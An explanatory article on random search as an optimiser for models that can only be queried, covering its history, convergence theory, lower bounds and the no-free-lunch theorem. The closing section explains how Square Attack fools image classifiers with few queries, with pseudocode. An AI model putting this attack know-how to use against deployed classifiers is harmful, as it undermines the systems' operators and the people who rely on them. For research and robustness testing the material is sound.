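# Random search as an optimiser for black-box models, and when more elaborate methods beat it

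## Optimising a model you can only query

Black-box optimisation is the search for an input that minimises or maximises a number, called the *objective*, when the searcher can measure the objective for any chosen input but cannot inspect the calculation behind it. In machine learning, that calculation usually involves a trained model. A *black-box model* is one whose outputs the searcher can see, but not its weights (the numbers that training sets) or its gradients (the rates at which the output changes with each part of the input). The searcher computes the objective from the model's output. In an attack on an image classifier, for example, the objective might be the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. One evaluation of the model on one input is a *query*, and the *query budget* is the number of queries the searcher may make.

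Random search is one of the oldest and simplest ways to optimise a model you can only query. It changes the input at random, queries the model, and keeps the change if the objective improves. It has often matched or beaten far more complicated optimisers on tasks ranging from fooling image classifiers to finding programs. It is less clear how much of that success is due to the method itself, because the choice of random changes, the starting point, the query budget and the quality of the feedback also affect the result.

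*Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics* (Doerr, 2018) sets out the usual theoretical model, which counts only queries. The function is unknown but belongs to a known class. The algorithm draws an input from a probability distribution, observes the function's value, and may then revise the distribution using every value observed so far. The *black-box complexity* of the class is the smallest average number of evaluations that any algorithm can guarantee on the hardest member of the class. Because computation between queries is not counted, some NP-hard problems, for which nobody knows a fast algorithm even with full access to the data, need only a modest number of queries. The model suits a service that charges for each call or limits the number of calls, but is less suitable when the optimiser's own computation uses most of the resources.

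### Why the gradient may be missing

Anyone who can get the gradient should normally use it. Nesterov (2011), in *Random gradient-free minimization of convex functions*, recalls a result from the early 1980s that if a function is an explicit sequence of differentiable operations, a program can compute all its partial derivatives with at most four times the computation needed to evaluate the function once. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so the gradient gives 150,528 slopes for the work of about four evaluations, whereas a query gives one value. Larson, Menickelly and Wild (2019), in *Derivative-free optimization methods*, note that people who have derivatives available sometimes give them up for convenience, and typically get less accurate results, need more computation or can handle only smaller problems.

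Often, though, an optimiser has to work without gradients. A company that runs a model on its own servers may return only outputs. Text is a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and no input lies halfway between two tokens, so even a known gradient need not lead to a valid change. A model may also be part of a pipeline that gradients cannot pass through. *Position* (Liu, Lang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of systems that combine neural networks with simulators, symbolic logic and external tools. Nesterov gives more practical reasons: old software that nobody can afford to modify, too little memory to store the intermediate results, and programmers' time that costs more than computer time.

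A *zeroth-order method* is an optimiser for these conditions. It uses only values or comparisons of the objective, never its true gradient.

### Adversarial examples and threat models

Security testers care about zeroth-order methods because an outside attacker can often only query the model. An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a model gets it wrong, although the alteration should not change the right answer. In the standard case, someone adds a faint pattern to a photograph of a cat, and a classifier mislabels it although a person still sees a cat.

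Without a limit on the alteration, the task would be trivial, since the attacker could replace the cat with a dog. The attacker therefore looks for a perturbation *δ* to the original image *x* that changes the classifier's answer on *x* + *δ* while the size of *δ* stays within a bound *ε*. If size is measured by the L∞ norm, no pixel value may change by more than *ε*, for instance 8 steps on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255. The L2 norm bounds the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, which allows large changes in a few places if the rest of the image barely changes. The L0 count limits how many values may change. Pixel distances have no direct counterpart in text, so testers more often restrict which tokens the attacker may add or replace.

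The bound is one part of a *threat model*, which states what the attacker wants, knows and may do. An untargeted attacker accepts any wrong label, while a targeted one needs a particular label. Some attackers see the probability of every label, and others see only the top label. A *white-box attack* uses the target's weights and gradients. The *attack success rate* is the share of targets on which an attack achieves its goal within its budget. Two rates are comparable only if their threat models match.

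Concealing the weights gives limited protection. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *A Primer on Zeroth-Order Optimization in Signal Processing and Machine Learning*, report that zeroth-order attacks, which use only the model's inputs and outputs, can be as effective as the best white-box attacks. This finding concerns their eventual effectiveness and leaves open how many queries they need. A service that limits queries may therefore stop an attack that would have succeeded with more.

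### Three procedures under one name

Researchers use "random search" for at least three procedures, and evidence about one may not apply to another. In the pseudocode below, *f* is an objective to minimise.

*Blind random sampling* draws candidates independently, without using earlier results, and keeps the best:

```
best ← a random input
repeat until the budget runs out:
    x ← a fresh random input
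    if f(x) < f(best): best ← x
```

*STORX* (2026), a software framework for designing mechanical structures, uses "random search" for this method of independent draws, which Larson and colleagues call "pure random search". Because no draw depends on another, all the queries can run at once. If each draw has probability *m* of landing in an acceptable region, the chance that *k* draws all miss is (1 − *m*)^*k*. A region that fills 5% of the input space therefore takes 59 draws for a 95% chance of at least one hit, whatever the shape of the objective. In a large space, however, good regions usually occupy a tiny share of the volume. Devroye and Krzyzak (2002) recommend random search as a benchmark for other algorithms and as a source of starting points.

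*Accept-if-better random search* changes the current best candidate and keeps the change only if the objective improves:

```
x ← a starting input
repeat until the budget runs out:
    y ← x + a random change
    if f(y) < f(x): x ← y
```

The program draws each random change from a probability distribution called the *proposal distribution*. Each step takes one query, because the program has already stored *f*(*x*).

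This procedure grew out of control engineering. Solis and Wets (1981), in *Minimization by Random Search Techniques*, credit Anderson with first proposing random search, before the Soviet engineer L. A. Rastrigin. Rastrigin (1960), in *Extremum control by means of random scan*, proposed a random method for keeping a system with many parameters at its best setting, and described a device that carried it out. In 1963 Rastrigin analysed the convergence of a version with a fixed step length. Stich, Müller and Gärtner (2011), in *Optimization of Convex Functions with Random Pursuit*, describe this version as choosing the direction of each step at random and accepting only steps that improve the result. In 1965 J. Matyas drew the steps from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution instead, and Solis and Wets credit Matyas with the first convergence proof for any random search.

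Changing from fixed to Gaussian steps lets a step land anywhere in principle, so the search will reach the neighbourhood of the best point if it runs for ever. Solis and Wets observe that it is easy to construct an objective that traps a search with bounded steps in a poor region. But the guarantee for Gaussian steps is weak. It requires only that the sampling never permanently miss any region of positive volume. Blind random sampling also meets that condition, so the guarantee gives no reason to prefer either procedure.

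Researchers have disagreed about how well random search works for nearly as long as the method has existed. Schumer and Steiglitz (1968), in *Adaptive step size random search*, varied the step length with the search's progress and reported that the result beat other methods once there were enough variables. White and Day (1971), in *An evaluation of adaptive step-size random search*, replicated and improved those results on a quadratic function, but found that the Fletcher–Powell method did better still. Fletcher–Powell follows gradients and estimates the objective's curvature as it goes, so a quadratic function, whose curvature is the same everywhere, is about the most favourable test for it.

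*Random-direction gradient estimation* uses random points to estimate a slope, and then takes a gradient-like step:

```
x ← a starting input
repeat until the budget runs out:
    u ← a random direction
    slope ← (f(x + μu) − f(x)) / μ
    x ← x − η · slope · u
```

Here *μ* is a small probing distance and *η* sets the length of the step. The search uses the probe *x* + *μu* only as a measurement and does not move there. If the objective gets worse along *u*, the search moves the opposite way, so a probe that worsens the objective is as useful as one that improves it. The search does not check whether the new *x* is better than the old one. A single gradient estimate is crude, but the average over many Gaussian directions equals the gradient of a smoothed objective, in which each value of *f* is replaced by an average over random nearby points.

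Accept-if-better search depends only on which of two values is lower, so replacing a probability with its logarithm does not affect the search. The replacement does change every step of the gradient estimate, which depends on the size of the difference between the values.

Papers use "random search" for different procedures. Nesterov introduces both the Gaussian accept-if-better rule and the slope formula, but applies the term to the slope formula. Larson and colleagues call that method "Nesterov random search". *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (Mania, Guy and Recht, 2018) uses the term for random-direction gradient estimation, which it applies to training control policies. Studies of how to tune a model's training settings mostly use it for blind random sampling. The evidence on attacking image classifiers and on searching over text mainly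 concerns accept-if-better random search, so from here on "random search" without qualification means that procedure.

### Finding a hidden string

A small puzzle illustrates the difference between blind sampling and random search. Someone hides a string of ten bits and scores each guess by the number of correct bits. There are 2^10 = 1,024 possible strings, so blind sampling has a 1 in 1,024 chance of success on each draw. It needs 1,024 draws on average, and 3,067 for a 95% chance of success.

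Random search can flip one randomly chosen bit at a time and keep the flip if the score rises. Suppose it starts with all ten bits wrong. The first flip is certain to help. Nine wrong bits then remain, a random flip hits one of them nine times in ten, and the next improvement takes 10/9 flips on average. The last wrong bit takes ten flips. In total the search needs

10/10 + 10/9 + 10/8 + … + 10/1 ≈ 29.3

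flips, plus one query to score the starting string. This is the coupon collector's problem, the classic question of how many random coupons a person must draw to own one of each kind. For *n* bits, *Probabilistic Tools for the Analysis of Randomized Optimization Heuristics* (2018) gives the answer as *n* times the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*n*, which is roughly *n* ln *n*. At 100 bits that comes to about 519 flips, against some 10^30 draws for blind sampling.

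A better start helps less than one might expect. A random string already has half its bits right on average, but the formula for this case in *Collecting Coupons with Random Initial Stake* (Doerr and Doerr, 2013) still gives about 22.3 flips. Most of the flips happen when only a few bits are still wrong, because nearly every flip then makes a correct bit wrong.

Even here, flipping each bit once, in order, and keeping the flips that help beats random search. It solves the puzzle in at most 11 queries because it never tests the same bit twice. For long strings, more elaborate methods combine the scores of many guesses to work out several bits together. *OneMax in Black-Box Models with Several Restrictions* (2015) gives the best achievable number of queries as order *n*/log *n*.

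If the score is only "match" or "no match", every wrong string scores the same, so no flip counts as an improvement until it completes the answer. A search that accepts only improvements gets stuck at its starting string unless that string is correct or one flip away, which is true of 11 of the 1,024 possible starts. The version in *Better Runtime Guarantees Via Stochastic Domination* (2018) also accepts ties, so it moves at random.

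| Procedure | Average tries, score counts correct bits | Average tries, score is match or no match |
|---|---|---|
| Blind sampling, repeats allowed | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Blind sampling, no repeats | 512.5 | 512.5 |
| One-bit flips from an all-wrong start, improvements only | 29.3 | never succeeds |
| One-bit flips from an all-wrong start, ties accepted | 29.3 | about 1,187 |

The wandering search does slightly worse than blind sampling because it keeps returning to strings it has already tried. No algorithm can do better than trying every string once in random order. *Choosing the Right Algorithm With Hints From Complexity Theory* (2021) gives the black-box complexity of the match-or-no-match problem as 2^(*n*−1) + 0.5, or 512.5 queries for ten bits, which this method achieves.

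An attacker may get either kind of score from a real model. If a classifier returns probabilities, the attacker can keep a change that lowers the correct label's probability from 0.91 to 0.90. If it returns only the top label, the attacker sees no change until the label flips, so the early part of the search resembles the match-or-no-match game. The puzzle is easier for random search in one respect, because each bit contributes to the score independently and an improvement never blocks a later one, which may not hold for real models.

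### The rivals

Finite-difference methods change one variable at a time slightly and measure the effect, so a single gradient estimate for the image above, which has 150,528 numbers, takes 150,528 extra queries. Evolution strategies draw a group of random changes and use the more successful ones to adjust the proposal distribution. The simplest of them, with one parent and one offspring, is accept-if-better random search with an adjustable step. Bayesian optimisation fits a probabilistic model of the objective to all past queries and uses it to choose the next one, which requires computation that Liu, Chen and colleagues describe as heavy. Surrogate-based methods, which include Bayesian optimisation, do much of their searching on a *surrogate model*, a stand-in for the target that the searcher has either fitted to past queries or trained separately. White-box gradient methods apply when the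 searcher has the model's weights, and they compute the exact slope in every input direction at once.

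## How the number of queries grows with dimension

Blind random sampling needs 59 draws for a 95% chance of reaching the best 5% of inputs, whether the input has two variables or a million. For the same chance, it needs 299 draws to reach the best 1% and 2,995 to reach the best 0.1%.

With many variables, however, a point in the best 5% can still be poor. Suppose the inputs fill a ball, the optimum is at the centre, and the objective is the distance from the centre. In *n* dimensions, an inner ball with a fraction *r* of the full radius holds a fraction *r*^*n* of the volume. The best 5% of inputs therefore extend to 0.05^(1/*n*) of the radius.

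| Variables | Distance from the optimum at the edge of the best 5%, as a share of the radius | Average draws to get within half the radius |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22% | 4 |
| 10 | 74% | 1,024 |
| 100 | 97% | about 10^30 |
| 1,000 | 99.7% | about 10^301 |

With 1,000 variables, even the best of a million draws typically lies 98.6% of the radius away from the optimum.

### The geometry of one random step

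Accept-if-better random search avoids this problem by drawing each candidate near the best one so far. How much a step can gain is easiest to work out on a round bowl, where the objective is the squared distance to the optimum. Let *ℓ* be the current distance, *s* the length of the step and *θ* the angle between the step and the line to the optimum. The new squared distance is

*ℓ*² − 2*ℓs* cos *θ* + *s*².

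The middle term is the gain from moving in the right direction, and *s*² is a penalty that applies to every step. A step helps only if cos *θ* is greater than *s*/(2*ℓ*).

In high dimensions this condition is hard to meet, because almost every random direction is nearly perpendicular to the line to the optimum. The typical size of cos *θ* is 1/√*n*, or about 0.03 for 1,000 variables. With that many variables, a step as long as the remaining distance needs a cosine above 0.5, which fewer than one direction in 10^60 has. A step of length *ℓ*/√*n* needs a cosine above only 0.016, which about 31% of directions have, but it gains little. Counting failures as zero, it removes on average about 0.4/*n* of the *gap*, which is the difference between the current objective and the best possible value. The search therefore needs about 1,750 queries to halve the gap at 1,000 variables.

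Most objectives are not round. In a long narrow valley, most directions lead up the walls, so the steps must be shorter still. The condition number *Q* measures this narrowness as the ratio of the steepest curvature to the shallowest. Golovin, Karro and colleagues (2019), in *Gradientless Descent*, worked out what one random step can achieve when *Q* is finite. Their result covers convex functions, which are bowl-shaped in the sense that a straight line between two points on the graph never passes below it. The curvature must also stay between a positive minimum *α* and a maximum *β*, so that *Q* = *β*/*α*. If the search draws a point uniformly from a ball of suitable radius around the current point, then with a probability of about a quarter the gap shrinks to at most

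1 − 1/(5*nQ*)

of its former size. The suitable radius is proportional to 1/√*n*, as on the round bowl.

The proof compares the volumes of two intersecting balls. The points at least as good as the current point *x* include a whole ball that touches *x*. Because the curvature is at most *β*, the objective cannot turn upward too soon along the downhill direction, so this ball's radius is at least the gradient's length divided by *β*. The curvature is also at least *α*, so the gradient's length is at least *α* times the distance from *x* to the optimum. The radius is therefore at least 1/*Q* of that distance.

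Landing in this ball guarantees only that the objective gets no worse. To guarantee a definite gain, Golovin and colleagues pick a target point 1/(5*nQ*) of the way from *x* to the optimum. By convexity, the gap to the optimal value is smaller at the target by at least that fraction. The target has its own ball of points that are at least as good as it is, and *x* lies just outside this ball. It remains to find how often a random step from *x* lands in the target's ball.

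The search draws its step from a ball around *x* whose radius is about 1/√*n* of the distance from *x* to the centre of the good ball. On this scale, the surface of the good ball is nearly flat and passes close to *x*. In high dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to any plane through its centre, so roughly a quarter of the sampling ball falls inside the good one. Steps from a much larger sampling ball would mostly miss the good ball because its surface curves away, and steps from a much smaller one would rarely reach it.

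### Finding the step length

With 1,000 variables and a condition number of 10, each query has about one chance in four of removing at least 1/50,000 of the gap. Halving the gap takes about 34,700 successes, or 139,000 queries, and reducing it a thousandfold takes about 1.4 million queries.

These figures assume that the search uses the right radius from the start, which here is about 0.2% of the distance to the optimum. In practice neither that distance nor the condition number is known, so the simpler of the two algorithms in Golovin and colleagues' paper tries a series of radii at every step. It starts with the width of the search space, halves the radius each time, draws one candidate at each radius, and moves to the best candidate if that beats the current point. One of the radii is always within a factor of two of a good one. If the search must locate the optimum to within a thousandth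 of the space's width, the series has about 16 radii, and the number of queries rises from 139,000 to 2.2 million. The other algorithm needs an upper bound on *Q*, which it uses to try only radii near a running estimate. With a bound of 10, it tries about nine radii at each step.

A search can also adjust its step length. The (1+1)-ES, an evolution strategy with one parent and one offspring, uses one query per step and lengthens the step after a success and shortens it after a failure. Morinaga, Fukuchi and colleagues (2022) proved in *Convergence Rate of the (1+1)-ES* that it approaches the optimum at a rate of at least order 1/(*nQ*) per query, without any prior information about the objective's curvature. They also proved that the rate cannot exceed about 1/*n*, so it depends on dimension even on the easiest functions.

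### Scaling and constants

An alternative is to measure the gradient by finite differences, which takes 1,001 evaluations for 1,000 variables. With *Q* = 10, a gradient step of the right length removes at least a tenth of the gap, so seven steps, or about 7,000 evaluations, are enough to halve it. The guarantee for random search is 139,000 evaluations for the same reduction.

Yet for both methods, the number of queries doubles when the number of variables, *n*, doubles. Finite differences need about *Q* gradients at *n* evaluations each, and random search needs about *nQ* steps at one evaluation each. The twentyfold difference is a constant factor, and part of it arises because the theorem's bound is loose. For the round bowl, where *Q* is 1, the theorem gives about 13,900 queries per halving, whereas the direct calculation above gave 1,750.

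Some of the disadvantage is real, though. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Exact-Value Zeroth-Order Complexity for Smooth Strongly Convex Optimization*, point out that *n* + 1 exact values are enough to find the bottom of a round bowl if its curvature is known. With 1,000 variables, that takes 1,001 evaluations, while random search would use 1,750 to get halfway. So even on the shape that suits it best, random search does worse than finite differences when the values are exact and the budget exceeds the number of variables. With a smaller budget, finite differences cannot complete a single gradient estimate, whereas random search can improve the input from its first query.

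### Rescaling the objective

The same guarantee extends to many non-convex functions, because accept-if-better search makes the same moves on a function as on any strictly increasing transformation of it. Golovin and colleagues therefore define a function's condition number as the lowest ratio *β*/*α* among all the functions that such a transformation could turn into it.

Suppose the objective is −exp(−*d*), where *d* is the distance to the optimum. Its slope is 0.37 at distance 1 but about 2 × 10^−9 at distance 20, so a method that takes steps proportional to the slope would hardly move from a distant start. Random search behaves exactly as it would on the round bowl, provided the model's output has enough decimal places to show the differences between points.

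Golovin and colleagues tested this transformation on quadratic functions with curvatures from 1 to 8. They compared their algorithms with Nesterov's accelerated version of random-direction gradient estimation, and gave the correct curvature limits to every algorithm that needed them. On the original functions, their faster algorithm was comparable to Nesterov's and reached a fairly low error much sooner at 50 or more dimensions. After the transformation, their algorithms progressed exactly as before, while Nesterov's built up speed slowly in the low-dimensional tests and then lost it slowly near the optimum.

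### Effective dimension

The *effective dimension* *k* is the number of directions in which the objective changes appreciably. It can be far lower than the number of variables. For example, a classifier's output might depend strongly on a hundred broad patterns in an image and hardly at all on other combinations of pixels.

Random search needs fewer queries when the effective dimension *k* is low, even if the important directions are unknown. If it draws steps from a Gaussian distribution, the part of each step that lies in the important directions is itself Gaussian, and the rest has no effect on the objective. The search can therefore take longer steps, proportional to 1/√*k* instead of 1/√*n*. Golovin and colleagues prove that each step then removes at least 1/(5*kQ*) of the gap with some fixed probability. Because *k* is unknown, the search has to try a wider range of step lengths, which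 multiplies the number of queries by a factor of order log *n*, so the total grows as *k* log *n* instead of *n*.

For a colour image with 150,528 numbers and a condition number of 10, the full-dimensional guarantee is about 21 million queries per halving. With an effective dimension of 100 and the same one-in-four chance of success, it would be about 14,000, not counting the queries needed to find the radius.

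In practice the remaining directions usually matter a little. Golovin and colleagues allow for this by adding a second function, which may depend on every variable but never exceeds *δ* in size. The fast rate still holds, at half the speed, as long as the gap is at least 60*δkQ*. This condition is strict even for a small *δ*. If *k* and *Q* are both 10 and *δ* is 0.0001, the guarantee stops applying once the gap falls below 0.6. For an objective that ranges from 0 to 1, such as a probability, it would cover only gaps of 0.6 or more.

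Golovin and colleagues also tested the idea on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with 17 sensor readings. They spread the readings over 200 inputs, which added variables to the controller but no new information, and expected a slowdown of about 3.5 times. After 10,000 queries the enlarged controller had a reward of 1,594, against 3,799 for the original. By 100,000 queries it had narrowed the gap, with 3,509 against 3,903, and its best result was eventually higher, at 4,342 against 4,064.

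Gradient-estimating methods can also exploit hidden simplicity, but they need their own assumptions. Liu and Yang (2021), in *A Dimension-Insensitive Algorithm for Stochastic Zeroth-Order Optimization*, compare several methods for which the number of queries grows only as a power of log *n*. Most of them require that only a few variables affect the objective at any given point, or that a few components account for most of the gradient. Liu and Yang's own method needs neither condition and assumes instead that the absolute values of the best solution's coordinates have a small sum, but its number of queries grows as 1/*ε*³, where *ε* is the permitted error, so reducing the error tenfold takes a thousand times as many queries.

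### The price in narrow valleys

Random search needs many more queries than accelerated gradient estimation when the condition number *Q* is high. In *n* dimensions, its query count grows as *nQ*, while accelerated gradient estimation needs only order *n*√*Q* queries. Acceleration adds momentum, which means each step continues part of the previous movement, so the search speeds up along the valley floor. Ignoring constants, this reduces the number of queries by a factor of about three when *Q* is 10 and a hundred when *Q* is 10,000.

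Golovin and colleagues prove that a better choice of radius cannot close this difference. They consider a search in a valley with one shallow direction and *n* − 1 steep ones, starting far from the optimum but almost on the valley floor. A step in a uniformly random direction goes mostly across the valley, so it climbs the walls unless it is very short. With high probability, no step of any length removes more than about 1/(*nQ*) of the gap, up to a logarithmic factor. This limit holds for every proposal distribution that is the same in all directions, but not for proposals stretched along the valley, such as those covariance adaptation can produce.

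Golovin and colleagues suspected that methods without gradients cannot be accelerated, and they presented invariance to rescaling as compensation for the slower rate. Later work showed that a method can be both accelerated and invariant to rescaling. In *Acceleration Exists! Optimization Problems When Oracle Can Only Compare Objective Function Values*, Lobanov, Gasnikov and Krasnov (2024) built an accelerated method that learns only which of two points is better. It picks one variable at random and finds the best value for it by repeated comparisons, which determines both the direction and the length of the step. It then uses momentum to move further from that point, even if the objective temporarily gets worse.

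The number of queries that Lobanov and colleagues' method needs depends on √*Q*. Because the method uses only comparisons, rescaling the objective does not affect it. On a test quadratic, it overtook ordinary gradient descent, which used true gradients. It must be given the minimum curvature in advance, which an attacker querying someone else's model would not know. Still, the method shows that random search needs extra queries because it draws steps equally in all directions and rejects every step that makes things worse, so it cannot use the information in comparisons that makes acceleration possible.

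### What no algorithm can avoid

The bounds so far concern particular methods, but other lower bounds apply to any algorithm. These depend on the class of functions and the feedback each query returns.

*Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization* (Jamieson, Nowak and Recht, 2012) studies objectives in *n* dimensions whose curvature is bounded above and below, when each value comes with independent random noise of variance *σ*². After *T* queries, the expected error of any algorithm on the hardest such function is at least of order √(*nσ*²/*T*), so halving the error takes four times as many queries. With noisy gradients, the error on the same functions falls faster, in proportion to 1/*T*.

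Jamieson and colleagues also considered comparisons that are sometimes wrong. If every comparison is right with the same probability, above one half, the error can fall exponentially, but each halving still takes at least order *n* comparisons. Counting bits suggests roughly the same requirement, because halving the size of an *n*-dimensional region means choosing among about 2^*n* smaller ones, and a comparison supplies at most one bit. If comparisons become less reliable as two values get closer, as happens with Gaussian noise, the error again falls only as 1/√*T*. In that case, an algorithm that keeps only the order of the values can match the dependence on *T* of one that uses the values themselves.

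An algorithm needs fewer noisy queries if it can make them in pairs that share the same noise. In *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization*, Duchi, Jordan and colleagues (2013) considered convex objectives defined as averages over random data, with a limit on the slope. If an algorithm can evaluate two inputs on the same data sample, much of the noise cancels in the difference, and order *n*/*ε*² pairs are necessary and sufficient for an error of *ε*. If each sample allows only one evaluation, the algorithm needs at least order *n*²/*ε*². With 1,000 variables and an error of 0.1, that is about 100,000 pairs against 100 million single evaluations, ignoring constants. Full gradients would need only about 100 samples, but each gradient contains *n* numbers. Duchi and colleagues conclude that if each of those numbers takes as much computation as one function value, paired evaluations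 and gradients require the same total computation.

Exact values are harder to analyse because a real number has infinitely many digits, so one answer could in principle contain unlimited information about the function. Until July 2026, the best algorithms and the best lower bounds for convex functions with bounded slope differed by a factor of *n*. *Closing the Oracle-Complexity Gap in Derivative-Free Convex Optimization* (Kerger, 2026) then gave a proof, found by the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, that every deterministic algorithm needs at least order *n*²/log *n* exact values to reach an error of order 1/√*n*. An algorithm from 1996 comes within logarithmic factors of this limit. If each query returns the full gradient, order *n* queries are enough.

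Kerger's bound does not cover random search, because its proof constructs the hard function for an algorithm whose every move is predictable. In the same month, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) addressed randomized algorithms in *Near-Optimal Lower Bounds for Randomized Algorithms in Exact Value Zeroth-Order Convex Optimization*. They drew the hard function at random before the algorithm starts and found that randomness does not help. With 1,000 variables, their bound is on the order of 100,000 queries for an error of 0.1 and a million for any error below about 0.03, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

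These hard functions have sharp creases, so they are not smooth. For smooth functions with bounded curvature, Wu and colleagues proved in September 2026 that deterministic algorithms need at least order *n*√*Q* exact function values, as long as the condition number *Q* is not too large for the dimension. With 1,000 variables, the proof covers *Q* up to roughly 25. Finite differences combined with acceleration achieve this rate.

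| Objective | Feedback | Algorithms covered | Queries needed, ignoring constants | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature bounded above and below | Values with independent noise | All | *nσ*²/*ε*² | Jamieson and colleagues |
| Curvature bounded above and below | Comparisons, right with a fixed probability | All | *n* log(1/*ε*) | Jamieson and colleagues |
| Convex, bounded slope, random data | Two values per sample | All | *n*/*ε*² pairs | Duchi and colleagues |
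| Convex, bounded slope, random data | One value per sample | All | *n*²/*ε*² | Duchi and colleagues |
| Convex, bounded slope | Exact values | Deterministic | *n*²/log *n*, for an error of order 1/√*n* | Kerger |
| Convex, bounded slope | Exact values | All | *n* times the smaller of *n* and 1/*ε*², less a logarithm | Zhang and colleagues |
| Curvature bounded above and below | Exact values | Deterministic | *n*√*Q*, for moderate *Q* | Wu and colleagues |
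| Curvature bounded above and below | Exact comparisons | Accept-if-better, same proposals in all directions | *nQ*, less a logarithm | Golovin and colleagues |

Every row contains at least one factor of *n*. An algorithm can avoid that factor only if the objective has extra structure, such as a low effective dimension.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

In 1997, David Wolpert and William Macready proved a *no-free-lunch theorem* showing that all algorithms that never repeat a query perform equally well when averaged over every possible function from a finite set of inputs to a finite set of values. On that average, a sophisticated optimiser does no better than blind sampling without repeats or an algorithm that deliberately moves towards worse values.

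This is because almost all of those functions assign unrelated scores to different strings, so an algorithm can't use its earlier queries to predict the scores of strings it hasn't tried. If each of the 1,024 ten-bit strings can have any whole-number score from 0 to 10, there are 11^1,024 possible functions, or about 10^1,066. Only 1,024 of them are versions of the hidden-string puzzle in which the score counts the correct bits.

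The theorem also holds for smaller collections of functions, provided that shuffling the inputs of any function in the collection always gives another function in the collection. The match-or-no-match version of the puzzle meets this condition because shuffling only changes which string is the match, so every algorithm that avoids repeats needs 512.5 queries on average. The version that counts correct bits does not meet it, because shuffling can give neighbouring strings very different scores. Random search relies on neighbouring strings having similar scores to finish in about 29 queries.

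The theorem therefore rules out an optimiser that is best on all problems. Optimisers may still perform differently on trained models, where a small change in the input usually causes only a small change in the output. The theorem also gives no reason to prefer random search, which itself relies on nearby inputs having related scores.

### From convex functions to neural networks

A neural network's output is generally not a convex function of its input, so none of the guarantees above applies to it directly. The argument about intersecting balls holds only if every point except the optimum has a ball of better points next to it. A local minimum has no such ball, because every small change makes the result worse, so a search with short steps stops there. Many networks are also piecewise linear. Their curvature is zero on each piece and unbounded at the creases between pieces, so the condition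 number is undefined.

The guarantees for non-convex functions are much weaker. Lobanov and colleagues show that their unaccelerated method finds a point where the slope is at most *ε* after a number of comparisons that grows roughly as *n*/*ε*². Such a point might be the optimum, a poor local minimum or a flat stretch on the way down. They get a stronger result for functions whose slope is always large where the value is far above the minimum. Some non-convex functions have this property, including the training objectives of some networks with more weights than they need, but an attacker changing a classifier's input can't be sure that the function being minimised does.

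Experiments suggest that random search can work well on non-convex functions too. Golovin and colleagues ran their algorithms on standard test functions with many local minima and narrow valleys, and reported better results than with Nesterov's accelerated method. The comparison somewhat favoured their algorithms, because every algorithm was given the same assumed curvature limits, 0.1 and 10, for every function, and Nesterov's method relies more heavily on those limits.

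Convex theory is still useful for showing which explanations of random search's success are implausible. With 10,000 queries to change an image of 150,528 numbers, random search over all of them would close less than 3% of the gap to the minimum, even on a perfectly round bowl with the ideal step length throughout. If an attack succeeds within such a budget, either the objective has far fewer effective dimensions, or the random changes are much better than steps in uniformly random directions, or the attacker needs only a small part of the possible improvement. The last condition often holds, because an attacker can stop as soon as the label changes.

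## Choosing the random changes: attacks on image classifiers

A random search that is equally likely to step in any direction could need millions of queries to make much progress on a colour image of 150,528 numbers. Square Attack, a random search published in 2019, fooled a standard image classifier after 73 queries on average. It uses the usual loop, which keeps a change only if it improves the result. Nearly all of its assumptions about images are in the proposal distribution, which draws squares of a single colour. In *Square Attack*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues also ran the same loop with other shapes, which helps show how much the choice of random changes matters.

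### How Square Attack works

Square Attack is for attackers who can see the score of every label. It tries to lower the *margin loss*, which is the score of the correct label minus the highest score of any other label. If the correct label, "cat", scores 0.70 and the next highest, "fox", scores 0.20, the margin loss is 0.50. The classifier makes a mistake once the margin loss falls below zero.

The L∞ limit *ε* applies to each number in the image separately, so the allowed images fill a cube around the original. At the cube's corners, every number has changed by exactly *ε*. Successful perturbations usually lie at or near a corner, so Square Attack searches only the corners, choosing a plus or a minus for each number. This is like the problem of the hidden string of bits, but with 150,528 bits, and each bit's effect on the score depends on the others.

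```
x ← the original image plus a random pattern of ±ε stripes
repeat until the label changes or the budget runs out:
    h ← side of the square, from a fixed schedule
    pick a random position for a square of h × h pixels
    for each colour channel: pick +2ε or −2ε at random
    y ← x with those amounts added throughout the square
    clip y to within ε of the original and to valid pixel values
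    if margin(y) < margin(x): x ← y
```

The steps of 2*ε* and the clipping keep the search at the corners. If the red value of a pixel is currently *ε* above the original, adding −2*ε* takes it to *ε* below. Adding +2*ε* would take it to 3*ε* above, but clipping returns it to *ε* above. In each channel, the whole square therefore ends up with the sign drawn for that channel, whatever signs it had before, except where a value is too close to black or white to move the full distance. A later square can also overwrite an earlier one, so the search can undo a change that is no longer useful.

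The squares shrink as the search goes on. In the main experiments the first ones cover 5% of the image, which is a side of 50 pixels if the image is 224 pixels wide. The schedule halves the area after 10 steps and again after 50, 200 and 1,000, so the side falls to 35, 25, 18 and 13 pixels. After 8,000 steps it is down to 3. A large square can change the scores a lot, but once the search has built up a good pattern, a large square mostly destroys it. Golovin and colleagues' algorithms deal with the same problem by spending several queries at every step on different step lengths. Square Attack spends none, because its schedule is fixed in advance. The initial area is the attack's only adjustable setting, and Andriushchenko and colleagues used the same value for all three ImageNet classifiers in their L∞ comparison. (ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs.)

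A square 50 pixels wide can go in 175 × 175 positions, with eight combinations of signs for the three colour channels, which gives 245,000 possible changes. The search can still reach an enormous number of images by layering squares, but it draws each change from this small set, and every change alters 7,500 numbers at once.

### Why squares suit convolutional filters

The classifiers in the original experiments are convolutional networks. Their first layer slides small grids of weights, called *filters*, across the image. At each position, a filter multiplies the pixels beneath it by its weights and adds up the results. Each output of an *s* × *s* filter therefore depends on one *s* × *s* window of pixels, and changing a pixel affects only the outputs whose windows contain it.

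An attacker can work out which shapes have the greatest potential effect without knowing the filter's weights. If a step changes some of the pixels in a window by at most *ε*, the filter's output changes by at most *ε* times the sum of the absolute weights on those pixels. This limit is highest when the step changes every pixel in the window. Andriushchenko and colleagues proved that, for a given number of pixels, a shape as close as possible to a square contains the most complete windows.

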